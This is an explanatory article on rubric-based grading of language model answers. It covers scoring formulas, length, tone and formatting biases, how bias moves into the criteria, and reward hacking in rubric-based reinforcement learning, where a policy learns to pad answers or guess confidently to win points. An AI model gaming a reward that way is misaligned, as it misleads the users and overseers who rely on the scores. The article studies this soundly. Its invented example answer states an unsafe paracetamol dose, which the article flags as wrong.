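# Rubric-based grading of language model outputs and the biases that remain

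## How a rubric turns an answer into a score

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with point values, against which a person or a language model grades an answer. Rubrics come from education. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that they show examiners which aspects of an answer to assess and what stronger or weaker work looks like on each. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, adopted rubrics because people ask these systems many questions that have no single right answer. A program can check a sum, but a person or a language model has to judge a letter to a landlord or advice about a headache. Since 2024, developers have used rubric scores to train models as well as to rank them.

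Many graders of text, human or machine, are known to favour answers that are long, fluent, confident in tone or neatly formatted, sometimes when the content is no better. A fixed list of criteria should reduce this bias, because a grader who must decide whether an answer gives the correct dose of a drug has less need to rely on a general impression. Researchers have tested whether it does, and whether the bias returns elsewhere in the process.

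### Three ways to grade

In holistic grading, the grader gives an answer one overall score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or calls a tie. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks language models by visitors' votes in such comparisons. In rubric grading, the grader gives a separate verdict on each criterion, usually "met" or "not met", and a formula combines the verdicts. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, notes that a grader may also receive a reference answer, which is an expert's answer to compare with the one under review.

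The boundary between rubric grading and holistic grading is blurry. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from one overall judgment, through scores on several dimensions, to individual yes-or-no propositions. Some developers give the grader the whole rubric and ask for a single number, a method called implicit aggregation. It is cheaper, but it hides how much each criterion contributed. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested a rubric prompt in which model graders scored five qualities from 1 to 5 and then named a winner in a separate field. The winner did not have to match the scores, so results from this kind of rubric prompt are about holistic grading guided by a list of criteria.

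Even separate verdicts may not be independent. Psychologists call it the halo effect when a good impression of one trait raises a rater's marks on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this effect as the reason for showing the grader one criterion at a time in its main runs. In other runs, the grader read the whole rubric at once and still returned one verdict per criterion.

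### Who writes the criteria

Experts write some rubrics by hand. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with between 10 and 30 criteria for each task. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, relies on physicians in the same way. Each PRBench criterion had to test exactly one thing, contain all the information needed to grade it, and be objective enough that most readers would agree on the verdict. The criteria together also had to cover every aspect of a perfect answer, which is the hardest of these requirements. Other experts later reviewed the criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them, but this figure doesn't measure whether any criteria were missing.

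Models also write rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt, based on reference answers.

Other developers apply one list to every prompt. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, has 129 criteria, of which 93 apply to every task and 36 only under certain conditions. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, place Constitutional AI, a training method that relies on a fixed set of written principles, at the general end of the range of rubrics. A general list is easy to inspect, and its author cannot tailor it to a favoured answer. But it can only contain items that suit every prompt, such as "the response is concise", so it cannot include the maximum dose of the drug a particular patient asked about.

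### The formula

Criteria with positive points describe things that a good answer contains or does. Criteria with negative points describe faults. The usual formula, which Akyürek and colleagues took over from HealthBench, is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points of positive criteria met} \;-\; \text{points of faults present}}{\text{sum of all positive points}}$$

The denominator includes only positive points. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) explains that the best possible answer earns all of these points and commits no faults, and that avoiding a fault adds nothing to the numerator. A perfect answer therefore scores 1, and a bad one can score below zero. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, deliberately keeps negative scores, arguing that a wrong answer that also contains fabrications misleads the reader, which is worse than being unhelpful. PRBench averages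 scores over all prompts and sets a negative average to zero.

In an invented example, somebody asks a language model, "I took ibuprofen for my headache and it hasn't helped. Can I take paracetamol as well?" A doctor writes six criteria for grading the answer.

The short answer reads: "Yes, a healthy adult can take both. Take no more than eight 500 mg tablets of paracetamol in 24 hours, and check that any cold remedy you use doesn't already contain it."

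The long answer runs to 400 words under bold headings. It begins with the history of both drugs, confirms that an adult can combine them, mentions cold remedies, and advises urgent care for a sudden, severe headache. It ends with tips about water, rest, a dark room, less screen time, regular meals, and a headache diary. In the middle, it confidently and wrongly states that twelve tablets a day are safe. Twelve tablets contain 6 g, and the usual adult limit is 4 g a day.

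| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that a healthy adult can take both drugs | +8 | met | met |
| Gives the correct daily maximum of paracetamol | +6 | met | not met |
| Names a warning sign that needs urgent care | +5 | not met | met |
| Warns that cold remedies may contain paracetamol | +4 | met | met |
| Suggests water or rest | +2 | not met | met |
| States an unsafe dose | −8 | absent | present |

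The positive points add up to 25. The short answer earns 8 + 6 + 4 = 18 and loses nothing, so it scores 18/25, or 0.72. The long answer earns 8 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 19, loses 8 for the unsafe dose, and scores 11/25, or 0.44. Its history lesson, headings and confident tone earn nothing because no criterion mentions them. A holistic grader who did not know the safe dose might well prefer the long answer.

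*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also gives credit for each fault avoided, and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all points instead of by the positive points alone. The short answer then scores (18 + 8)/33, or 0.79, and the long one 19/33, or 0.58. The gap narrows from 0.28 to 0.21, and a blank page, which scores 0 under the usual formula, gets 0.24 because it contains nothing unsafe. Scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing which formula each used.

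### Length, fluency, confidence and formatting

Each of these four features can raise a score fairly, by making the answer better, or through bias, when the grader takes it as a sign of a quality the answer lacks.

Length is the clearest case. The long answer above deserves the five points because it warns about sudden, severe headaches and the short one doesn't. Length becomes a bias when extra words raise the score without adding anything the reader needed. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits quality along these lines into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as consistency and freedom from toxic content, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length.

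Fluency, or smooth and grammatical prose, is a merit when clumsy prose would confuse the reader, and in a job application it may be a large part of the task. It becomes a source of bias when graders reward it in place of truth. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that graders rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), experimenters inserted four true statements into the reasoning that accompanied an answer. The insertions broke the flow without changing the answer, yet nearly every model grader then accepted fewer answers. Stray remarks may be a good reason to trust reasoning less, though, so this experiment alone doesn't prove a bias.

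A grader is biased if it lets an answer's tone decide whether a statement is true. A confident tone is a good sign when the writer is usually right when confident, and an honest "I'm not sure" is a good sign when the matter is in doubt. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that participants relied too much on strongly worded answers in every language tested. Model graders can react differently. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested strengtheners, such as "very confidently", and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure", and found that most model graders marked answers down for both, and more heavily for weakeners.

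Formatting here means headings, bold type, lists, links and emojis, which *From Lists to Emojis* groups under format bias. Some formatting makes an answer easier to use, as numbered steps do in assembly instructions. To estimate how much of the preference for formatting reflects readability, Soumik showed two people 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting. On average they preferred the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of five model graders preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap between the people and those four models is wide, though the sample is small.

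### Relocation

A bias relocates when it stops affecting the score through the grader's overall impression and instead affects it through the choice and weights of the criteria, errors in the verdicts, or omissions. Small changes to the headache example show all three.

Suppose the doctor likes thorough answers and adds four criteria worth two points each: a dark room, less screen time, regular meals, and a headache diary. The positive points now total 33. The short answer scores 18/33, or 0.55. The long answer meets all four new criteria and scores 19/33, or 0.58, so it ranks higher despite the unsafe dose. The grader applied the rubric correctly, and the preference for length comes from the choice of criteria and their points. *MBABench-2.0* guards against one form of this by giving each category of criteria a fixed share of the total, so splitting a category into more items does not increase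 its weight. This does not correct a category whose share was too large to begin with.

Suppose a careless grader applies the original six criteria. He sees a daily maximum stated firmly under a bold heading and accepts it as correct. He also overlooks the fault, so the long answer scores 25/25. These are verdict errors, wrong decisions on whether an answer meets a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues found model graders giving credit when an answer touched on the right topic without making the required claim, or when it supplied only one of two things the criterion required. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes a related failure called criteria entanglement, in which model graders tend to give similar scores on every dimension even when the answer is plainly weaker on some, much like the halo effect in people.

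Finally, suppose the doctor did not think to list an unsafe dose as a fault. Without that criterion, the long answer scores 19/25, or 0.76, and beats the short one at 0.72, even though every remaining verdict is correct. An omission is a quality that matters but that no criterion covers. Omissions are hard to avoid because, as Mahmoud and colleagues point out, an author can list the facts an answer should contain (presence criteria), but it is harder to list everything it should avoid (absence criteria), since an answer can be misleading, bloated or subtly false in more ways than anyone can write down.

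Limiting a rubric's length also causes omissions. In *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), models that drafted rubrics from source documents found many relevant requirements, but the ranking step dropped a large share of them when the rubric had to be short. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because a model decided whether two criteria were equivalent, and no one checked its judgments.

### Telling a reduced bias from a relocated one

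A weaker link between length and score does not show whether a grader rewards length itself, because longer answers may really be better. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length, headings, bold type and lists to the statistical model behind the site's ranking, which changed the rank of several models. They acknowledge that the analysis is observational. A worked explanation, for example, makes an answer both longer and better, and the adjustment cannot separate the two effects. PRBench's comparison of scores with response lengths has the same limit. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about as well on finance as models that wrote much longer answers, so that score did not require such length, but padding might still have raised it.

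An experimenter can measure a bias better by holding the content fixed and varying one feature. Soumik wrote 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so an unbiased grader should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured the shorter answers. Another 25 pairs set a complete answer against a cut-off version of it. All five graders preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of cases, so none of them was simply averse to length. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) applied the same method to tone, swapping hedged, neutral and confident wording into otherwise identical explanations and checking that the swaps had not changed their length.

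The size of length bias depends heavily on the grader and on how one measures it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found length bias below 0.011 for all 21 model graders it tested on one pairwise benchmark, but cautions that the result may not hold for other rubrics or tasks.

Fixed-content tests are good at exposing verdict errors and criteria that directly reward the feature being tested, such as points for headings. They reveal little about missing criteria, because if two answers share every fault, comparing them cannot show that the rubric lacks a criterion for one of those faults.

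To find what a rubric omits, a study has to compare rubric scores with a measure of quality that does not depend on the rubric. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) marked the errors in 300 examples per error type themselves and compared their marks with those of paid online workers. The workers missed more factual errors overall, and missed still more when the answer was assertive. Mahmoud and colleagues had strong model graders compare the same answers with and without the rubric. This costs far less than expert labour, but a grader without a rubric is a holistic grader, subject to all four effects. Its disagreement with the rubric is most convincing when it goes against the usual bias, for instance when it rates the shorter answer higher.

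### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt (sixteen in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), and a grader scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats over thousands of prompts. Shan and Shao write the usual goal as the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. A reward that comes from a rubric is called a rubric reward. Rule-based rewards, which scored answers against written safety rules, were an early form in 2024. The algorithm receives only the score, so a point given by mistake counts as much as one the answer earned. If the careless grader from the headache example were used in training, each round would push the policy towards long, assured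 answers with a wrong dose, since those score 1.00 and the accurate one scores 0.72. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls. An occasional wrong verdict may do little harm in a ranking, but in training the policy can learn to write the kind of answer that the grader misjudges.

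## Theory: what splitting a judgment into criteria can and cannot remove

Averaging verdicts over more criteria reduces the random errors in a rubric score, but it does not remove a bias that shifts all the verdicts in the same direction. Long or overconfident answers can also score well even when every verdict is correct.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose a rubric has K equally weighted criteria, and the grader's error on each verdict has two parts. The independent part comes from slips that affect one criterion and not the others, such as overlooking a number. The shared part pushes every verdict on an answer in the same direction, as a liking for polished prose would. Let σ be the standard deviation (the typical size) of the independent part and τ that of the shared part. The score is the average of the verdicts, so the variance of its error is:

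$$\text{Var}(\text{error}) = \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

Only the independent part shrinks as K grows. With σ = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, the typical errors are:

| Number of criteria | Independent part | Shared part | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Going from one criterion to ten removes more than half of the error, and going from ten to a hundred removes only about a quarter of what is left. The error that the criteria share makes up 10% of the error variance with one criterion and 92% with a hundred. A long rubric therefore gives a steadier score, but nearly all of its remaining error is bias.

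The formula assumes equal weights. In the headache rubric, which has points of 8, 6, 5, 4, 2 and −8, the six criteria reduce independent error only as much as three equally weighted ones would. That rubric also magnifies shared error. A grader who likes the prose tends both to grant the positive criteria and to overlook the fault, so the bias can affect 33 points, but the usual scoring formula divides by only the 25 positive points. Shifting every verdict by 0.10 in the answer's favour therefore raises the score by 0.13.

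A shared error distorts a ranking only if it varies between answers, for example with their polish, because uniform leniency raises all scores equally. τ is also fixed in the formula, although better wording may reduce it. A grader's general impression can affect the score for "Explains the dosing well" more than the score for "Gives the maximum as 4 g a day". If rubrics do reduce a shared bias, it must be because their criteria are specific, since the number of criteria has no effect on it.

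Most measurements of the shared error compare several graders rather than several criteria, but the same arithmetic applies. If the errors of K votes have an average correlation of ρ, the votes are worth K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that cannot exceed 1/ρ. In the example above, ρ is 0.1, so a hundred verdicts are worth about nine independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine model graders, which made their votes worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The errors also leaned toward the label "contradiction", which made up 51% of the wrong answers but was the right answer for only 16.5% of items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten graders were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that differences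 in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the shared errors.

Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), votes from copies of the same grader had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At those correlations, any number of copies is equivalent to at most about 1.1 independent votes for Qwen3 or 1.5 for MiniMax.

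The measurement closest to rubric grading comes from essay marking, where one grader scores several traits of the same essay. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) estimated the halo effect in twelve model graders with a statistic meant to set aside real differences in the writers' ability. The average correlation between traits was 0.26. If all of that were shared error, even an endless list of traits would be worth only about four independent verdicts. This is a rough guide because trait marks are not yes-or-no verdicts.

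Grading each criterion separately doesn't remove a grader's bias toward polished prose, because the grader still reads the same answer each time and the bias can affect every verdict.

Errors can also spread because criteria depend on one another. Lv and colleagues (2026), as reported in the survey by Chen and colleagues, found that adding up points treats each criterion as a separate contribution, while real rubrics contain prerequisites. Suppose one criterion asks for the correct diagnosis and another for the reasons behind it. A grader who accepts a wrong diagnosis will probably accept the reasons too, so the answer gets credit twice for a single mistake.

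### Why extra sentences pay

Now suppose the grader makes no mistakes. An answer meets 5 of 9 one-point criteria, so it scores 5/9, or 0.56. Its writer considers adding five more sentences. Each has a 20% chance of meeting one more criterion and a 5% chance of containing a false claim that the rubric does not penalize.

On average the five sentences meet 5 × 0.20 = 1 more criterion, which raises the expected score to 6/9, or 0.67. The chance that at least one sentence contains a false claim is:

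$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

The score rises by a fifth, and nearly one answer in four gains a new falsehood. The rubric creates this incentive to write more, although the grader has shown no preference for length, because it awards points for meeting criteria and deducts none for errors the criteria don't cover. Training will favour longer answers if extra sentences raise the score on average, even if the policy never sees the criteria.

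The 20% chance must fall as the answer meets criteria, because fewer remain. A more realistic version gives each unmet criterion a 5% chance of being met per added sentence, so four unmet criteria give 20% at the start. Twenty added sentences then raise the expected score to 0.84, with a 64% chance of at least one false claim. Each further sentence adds less to the expected score than the one before, but the expected gain stays above zero while any criterion remains unmet.

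A penalty changes this. If a sentence has a chance q of earning w points and a chance f of making a false claim that costs v, it pays only when:

$$q\,w > f\,v$$

With the original numbers, the penalty for a false claim must exceed four points before the first extra sentence lowers the expected score. A one-point penalty would discourage further sentences only once a single criterion remained unmet. The penalty also works only on faults that the rubric covers and the grader notices.

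The incentive to add sentences disappears when the answer already meets every criterion, when more sentences have no chance of meeting another one, or when the rubric penalizes length enough. It is weaker if additions can make the answer fail criteria it had met, for example by contradicting a correct dose. Some of the extra length also improves the answer, since the rubric's author wanted the additional criterion met. Whether the reader benefits overall depends on how harmful the false claims are, and a one-in-twenty chance of a dangerous dose outweighs the benefit of one more tip about headaches.

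### Why guessing pays

The same reasoning applies to a single claim that the writer is unsure of. Suppose a correct claim earns w points, a wrong one costs v, and leaving it out earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, guessing has an expected value of pw − (1 − p)v, which is positive when:

$$p > \frac{v}{v + w}$$

When v is zero, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. In the headache rubric, the correct daily maximum earns 6 points and an unsafe dose loses 8. If a wrong figure would be unsafe, a model should therefore name one only when it is more than 57% sure of it. A figure that is too low is wrong but not unsafe, so a cautious guess loses no points. Without the criterion for unsafe doses, no guess would lose points.

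Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that with no penalty for mistakes, abstaining never gives a model the highest expected score, whatever it believes about the answer. Their proof covers any test that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, which is the formula above with w = 1. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%.

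Kalai and colleagues also examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a model grades answers to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. From its grading instructions, they argue that "I don't know" may earn only 3 or 4, the marks for a response that doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations earns 5 or 6. They did not measure the scores. WildBench uses a single overall mark, so it doesn't show how abstention would score under a rubric with separate criteria. A rubric that lists false claims as faults can avoid the problem if the deductions are large enough.

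An experiment in a later paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows how strongly the penalty affects which model looks better. The researchers gave four models 4,326 short factual questions. In one condition, the models simply answered. In the other, each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The models were not told how wrong answers would be scored.

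| Model | No penalty, simple answer | No penalty, with check | Penalty of 1, simple answer | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but it lowered every score when errors carried no penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the experimenters stated the scoring rule in the question, the check helped all four models at every penalty, including zero. At zero, a different version of the check chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

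The threshold formula assumes that a model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. At stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A penalty lowers an overconfident model's score, but it doesn't by itself make the model's estimates more accurate.

The formula also explains why a model names a dose when it should leave one out, but it explains little about tone, because "I think it's eight tablets" and "it's definitely eight tablets" meet the same criterion. As written, that criterion rewards neither hedging nor certainty, so any reward for confident wording must come from the grader or from another criterion. In longer answers, a model can also spread a guess over several claims. If a criterion gives credit for mentioning migraine and nothing penalises wrong suggestions, listing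 six possible causes is safer than choosing one, so the incentive to guess becomes an incentive to write more.

### Treating verdicts as evidence of one quality

Adding up points is not the only way to turn verdicts into a reward. Examiners have long used item response theory to estimate a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, allowing for the fact that some questions are harder or more revealing than others. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply it to rubrics. They assume that each answer has a single underlying quality, z, and that the chance of meeting criterion j (or of avoiding the fault, for an absence criterion) is:

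$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The difficulty b is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination a sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small neural network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and new verdicts update it during training. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts on the answer, with a mild pull towards zero:

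$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_{j\,\text{met}} \log P_j(z) + \sum_{j\,\text{not met}} \log\big(1 - P_j(z)\big) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma_z^2}\right]$$

Suppose two criteria are worth one point each, an easy one with b = 0 and a hard one with b = 2, and a and σ_z are both 1. An answer that meets neither criterion gets a reward of about −0.52, one that meets only the easy criterion gets 0.43, one that meets only the hard criterion gets 0.62, and one that meets both gets 1.39. Adding up points would give the same score to the two answers that meet one criterion each. Ties matter in training because the algorithm learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. In the data Yazdani and colleagues used, between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group.

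They also prove that meeting one more criterion always raises the reward if the other verdicts and the criteria's parameters stay the same. The new formula therefore still leaves an incentive to add sentences. It also can't correct for omissions from the rubric, since no method of combining verdicts can use a missing criterion.

The model needs three assumptions: all criteria reflect one quality, better answers are more likely to meet each of them, and the verdicts are independent once that quality is known. The first two can fail, as in the length example, where a longer answer tends to meet more presence criteria but fewer absence criteria, so no single scale describes both. Near-duplicate criteria violate the third assumption by counting the same evidence twice.

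An error shared across criteria is a more serious problem, because anything that moves the verdicts together is counted as quality in the model. If polish makes a grader more lenient on every criterion, the model will overestimate z for polished answers. Yazdani and colleagues tested the independence assumption and found that the fitted quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. This supports the model as a description of the verdicts, but the explained part would also include any dependence caused by leniency toward polish.

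A test with deliberately corrupted verdicts supports the same conclusion. It compared the training signal from corrupted verdicts with the signal from clean ones, on a scale where 100 means an identical direction. When the errors fell on 30% of the criteria, the item response reward preserved the signal better than the plain share of criteria met in all 19 comparisons, by 5.1 points on average. When the errors gave undeserved credit to longer answers, the plain share did better in all 19, by 1.2 points. The second gap is small, and the test somewhat favours the plain share because its clean version is the target. Still, the test gives no sign that the item response reward corrects a length bias in the verdicts.

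In training with Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method raised the average share of criteria met across four datasets by 1.7 percentage points over training on points. The difference was −0.2 percentage points for the smaller Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each condition had one training run. These are rubric scores, so they can't show whether the answers improved in ways the criteria missed.

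In all 12 combinations of dataset and model, the trained policies also wrote shorter answers than those trained on points. Averaged over the datasets, the median length was 11% to 48% lower, depending on the model. The theory alone did not predict this, because the formula does not include length and the reward still rises with each criterion met. The result does show that much of the length produced by training on points was not needed for a similar rubric score.

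## Studies of people who grade with rubrics

Teachers and examiners used rubrics long before language models existed, and educational researchers have studied how well rubrics work. They call scoring "analytic" when a rater marks several criteria separately. They have found, in line with the theory, that rubrics make raters more consistent but that consistent raters can still share a bias.

### Agreement between raters

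Jonsson and Svingby (2007), in *The Use of Scoring Rubrics*, reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scores more reliable, meaning that different raters score the same work more similarly. The benefit was greatest when the rubric was analytic, covered a specific topic, and came with sample answers or rater training. They also concluded that a rubric alone does not ensure that scores are valid, that is, that they measure the intended quality. If all raters reward long essays regardless of content, their scores are reliable but not valid. *A review of rubric use in higher education* likewise reports that rubrics tend to help raters interpret students' work in the same way, and calls for more attention to validity.

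Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, measured the gain in agreement among teachers who decided students' overall grades. Teachers agreed on 66% of grades under the analytic method and 46% under the holistic one. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Kappa was 0.60 for analytic grading and 0.41 for holistic grading.

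The two methods differed much less in how well teachers agreed on the ranking of students, with average correlations of 0.97 and 0.94. Teachers largely agreed about which students were better under either method, and the analytic method mainly helped them agree on the grade. If the same holds for language models, a rubric would help more in deciding whether an answer is good enough than in deciding which of two answers is better. The comparison is indirect, though, because these were overall grades for students, not marks for single pieces of work.

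Raters are also still somewhat inconsistent when they use a rubric. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* reports assimilation effects, in which raters pull an essay's score towards the scores they gave just before it. The order of the essays is unrelated to their quality, and no rubric criterion can correct for its effect.

### Halo and length

Raters can agree closely and still show a halo effect. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of how supervisors rate nurses, describes research by Sheridan and colleagues in ten nursing homes. The scales tied each score to a description of specific behaviour, and independent raters gave similar scores, but the scores were still lenient and showed a halo effect. The study is old, and the review questions whether it describes current practice. The review also cites Kim's finding that the order of the criteria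 influences the halo effect.

Correlated marks alone do not prove a halo effect, because a good writer tends to do well on several traits at once. To separate these explanations, Hosking and colleagues gave paid online workers a set of model answers that included some written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant to the prompt shown, but their facts were as likely to be true as those in the model's other answers. The researchers instructed workers to judge whether a statement was true regardless of the request.

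The workers correctly marked the misplaced answers down for relevance. They also reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in them, although the mismatch with the prompt should have affected neither. They did not report more repetition or worse formatting, so the bad impression affected only some of the other criteria. Part of the effect may come from a misunderstanding, since a worker could reasonably call a summary of the wrong article false.

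Longer essays also tend to get higher marks. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) analysed a large set of scores from highly trained raters and found that length was related to the score even after they accounted for the writers' language proficiency. The relationship therefore can't be explained just by more proficient writers producing longer essays, but the longer essays may have earned higher marks by developing their arguments further. Researchers still dispute how much of the effect is bias.

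Hosking and colleagues saw a similar pattern in overall ratings of model answers. Workers preferred longer answers up to the point where they became repetitive. This comparison did not hold content fixed either.

Educational researchers have reported that raters who had to use a rubric concentrated on mechanics, such as spelling and grammar, and tended to overlook content. Mechanics are easy to check, so a rater short of time may give them more attention than the rubric's author intended.

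### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether people can judge facts separately from tone when the form asks them to. They had a language model answer requests with one of four hidden instructions added at the start, or with none as a baseline. The instructions were to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to use simple language, and to use complex language. Ratings by a separate group of workers confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone of the answers.

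Other workers then gave a yes-or-no verdict on each type of error, including factual errors. Their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The table shows the share of answers in which these workers and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused the request.

| Tone requested | Workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
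| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, the researchers found more errors and the workers found fewer. The workers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in uncertain answers, but at less than a tenth of that rate in assertive ones. The workers' verdicts alone would have made the assertive answers look the most accurate of the three groups, when they were probably the least accurate. Complex language had no such effect. Workers found factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded answers and 4.4% of the complex ones.

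The instructions to sound uncertain also tended to make answers shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in those answers. Comparing the two groups of graders within each tone avoids most of this problem. The researchers' own marks are a greater weakness, because the researchers knew what they were testing and could recognise the tone. They marked 300 answers, about 60 for each of the five instructions, so each of their percentages in the table is based on at most about 15 answers with errors.

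The workers also had little time. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and median pay was a little over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent less than three minutes on each pair. Few people could check every fact in two answers that quickly, so the workers may have relied on tone instead. The models date from 2023, so the error rates are a poor guide to today's models. The study still shows that a separate criterion for factual accuracy does not stop a grader who doesn't check the facts from relying on tone.

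Listing the criteria made workers give more weight to the errors they noticed. Workers who rated quality without a list of errors gave much less weight to factual errors than to refusals. When workers first checked for errors, their overall ratings correlated more strongly with almost every type of error. However, the workers in the tone experiment still missed most of the factual errors.

### When to write the criteria

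One reason to fix criteria before grading is that evaluators may otherwise change them to favour one group. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked participants to evaluate applicants for jobs that people associate with one gender. In one experiment the job was police chief, and the applicant was a man or a woman with either street experience or formal education. Participants rated education as more important for the job when a male applicant had it than when he lacked it. They favoured the men by changing their view of which qualifications the job required, not by describing the men as better qualified.

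In another experiment, participants committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared. A grader who likes the long answer in the headache example could decide, after reading it, that warning signs matter more than the correct dose. Writing the rubric before reading the answers prevents this.

Committing to criteria early works less well against a preference that is part of the rubric writer's idea of quality. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants could set fair criteria because they did not yet know which applicant the criteria would favour. But the doctor in the headache example who liked thorough answers could have added the extra criteria before seeing any answers.

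The case against fixing criteria too early comes from a study of software developers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and asks users to grade a model's outputs with a thumbs up or down. In the task they were given, a model had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Each participant had up to 40 minutes to build a set of automatic checks.

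Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. The researchers called both changes "criteria drift." For example, two participants began with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. Another participant was unsure whether the model could use a name that appeared in the tweet only as a hashtag, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

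The two kinds of drift affect bias differently. Adding a criterion for a new fault repairs an omission. Relaxing "every" to "most" may correct a rule that was too strict, or it may lower the standard to suit the model's output, much as Uhlmann and Cohen's participants adjusted the job requirements to suit the male candidate. A fixed rubric prevents such lowering but keeps its original omissions.

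Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would ever settle completely, because participants adapted them to the particular outputs they saw. They compare this to the way courts keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive. A study of nine people in one short session cannot show whether criteria would become stable with longer practice, but the researchers note that teachers also revise their rubrics as they mark more work.

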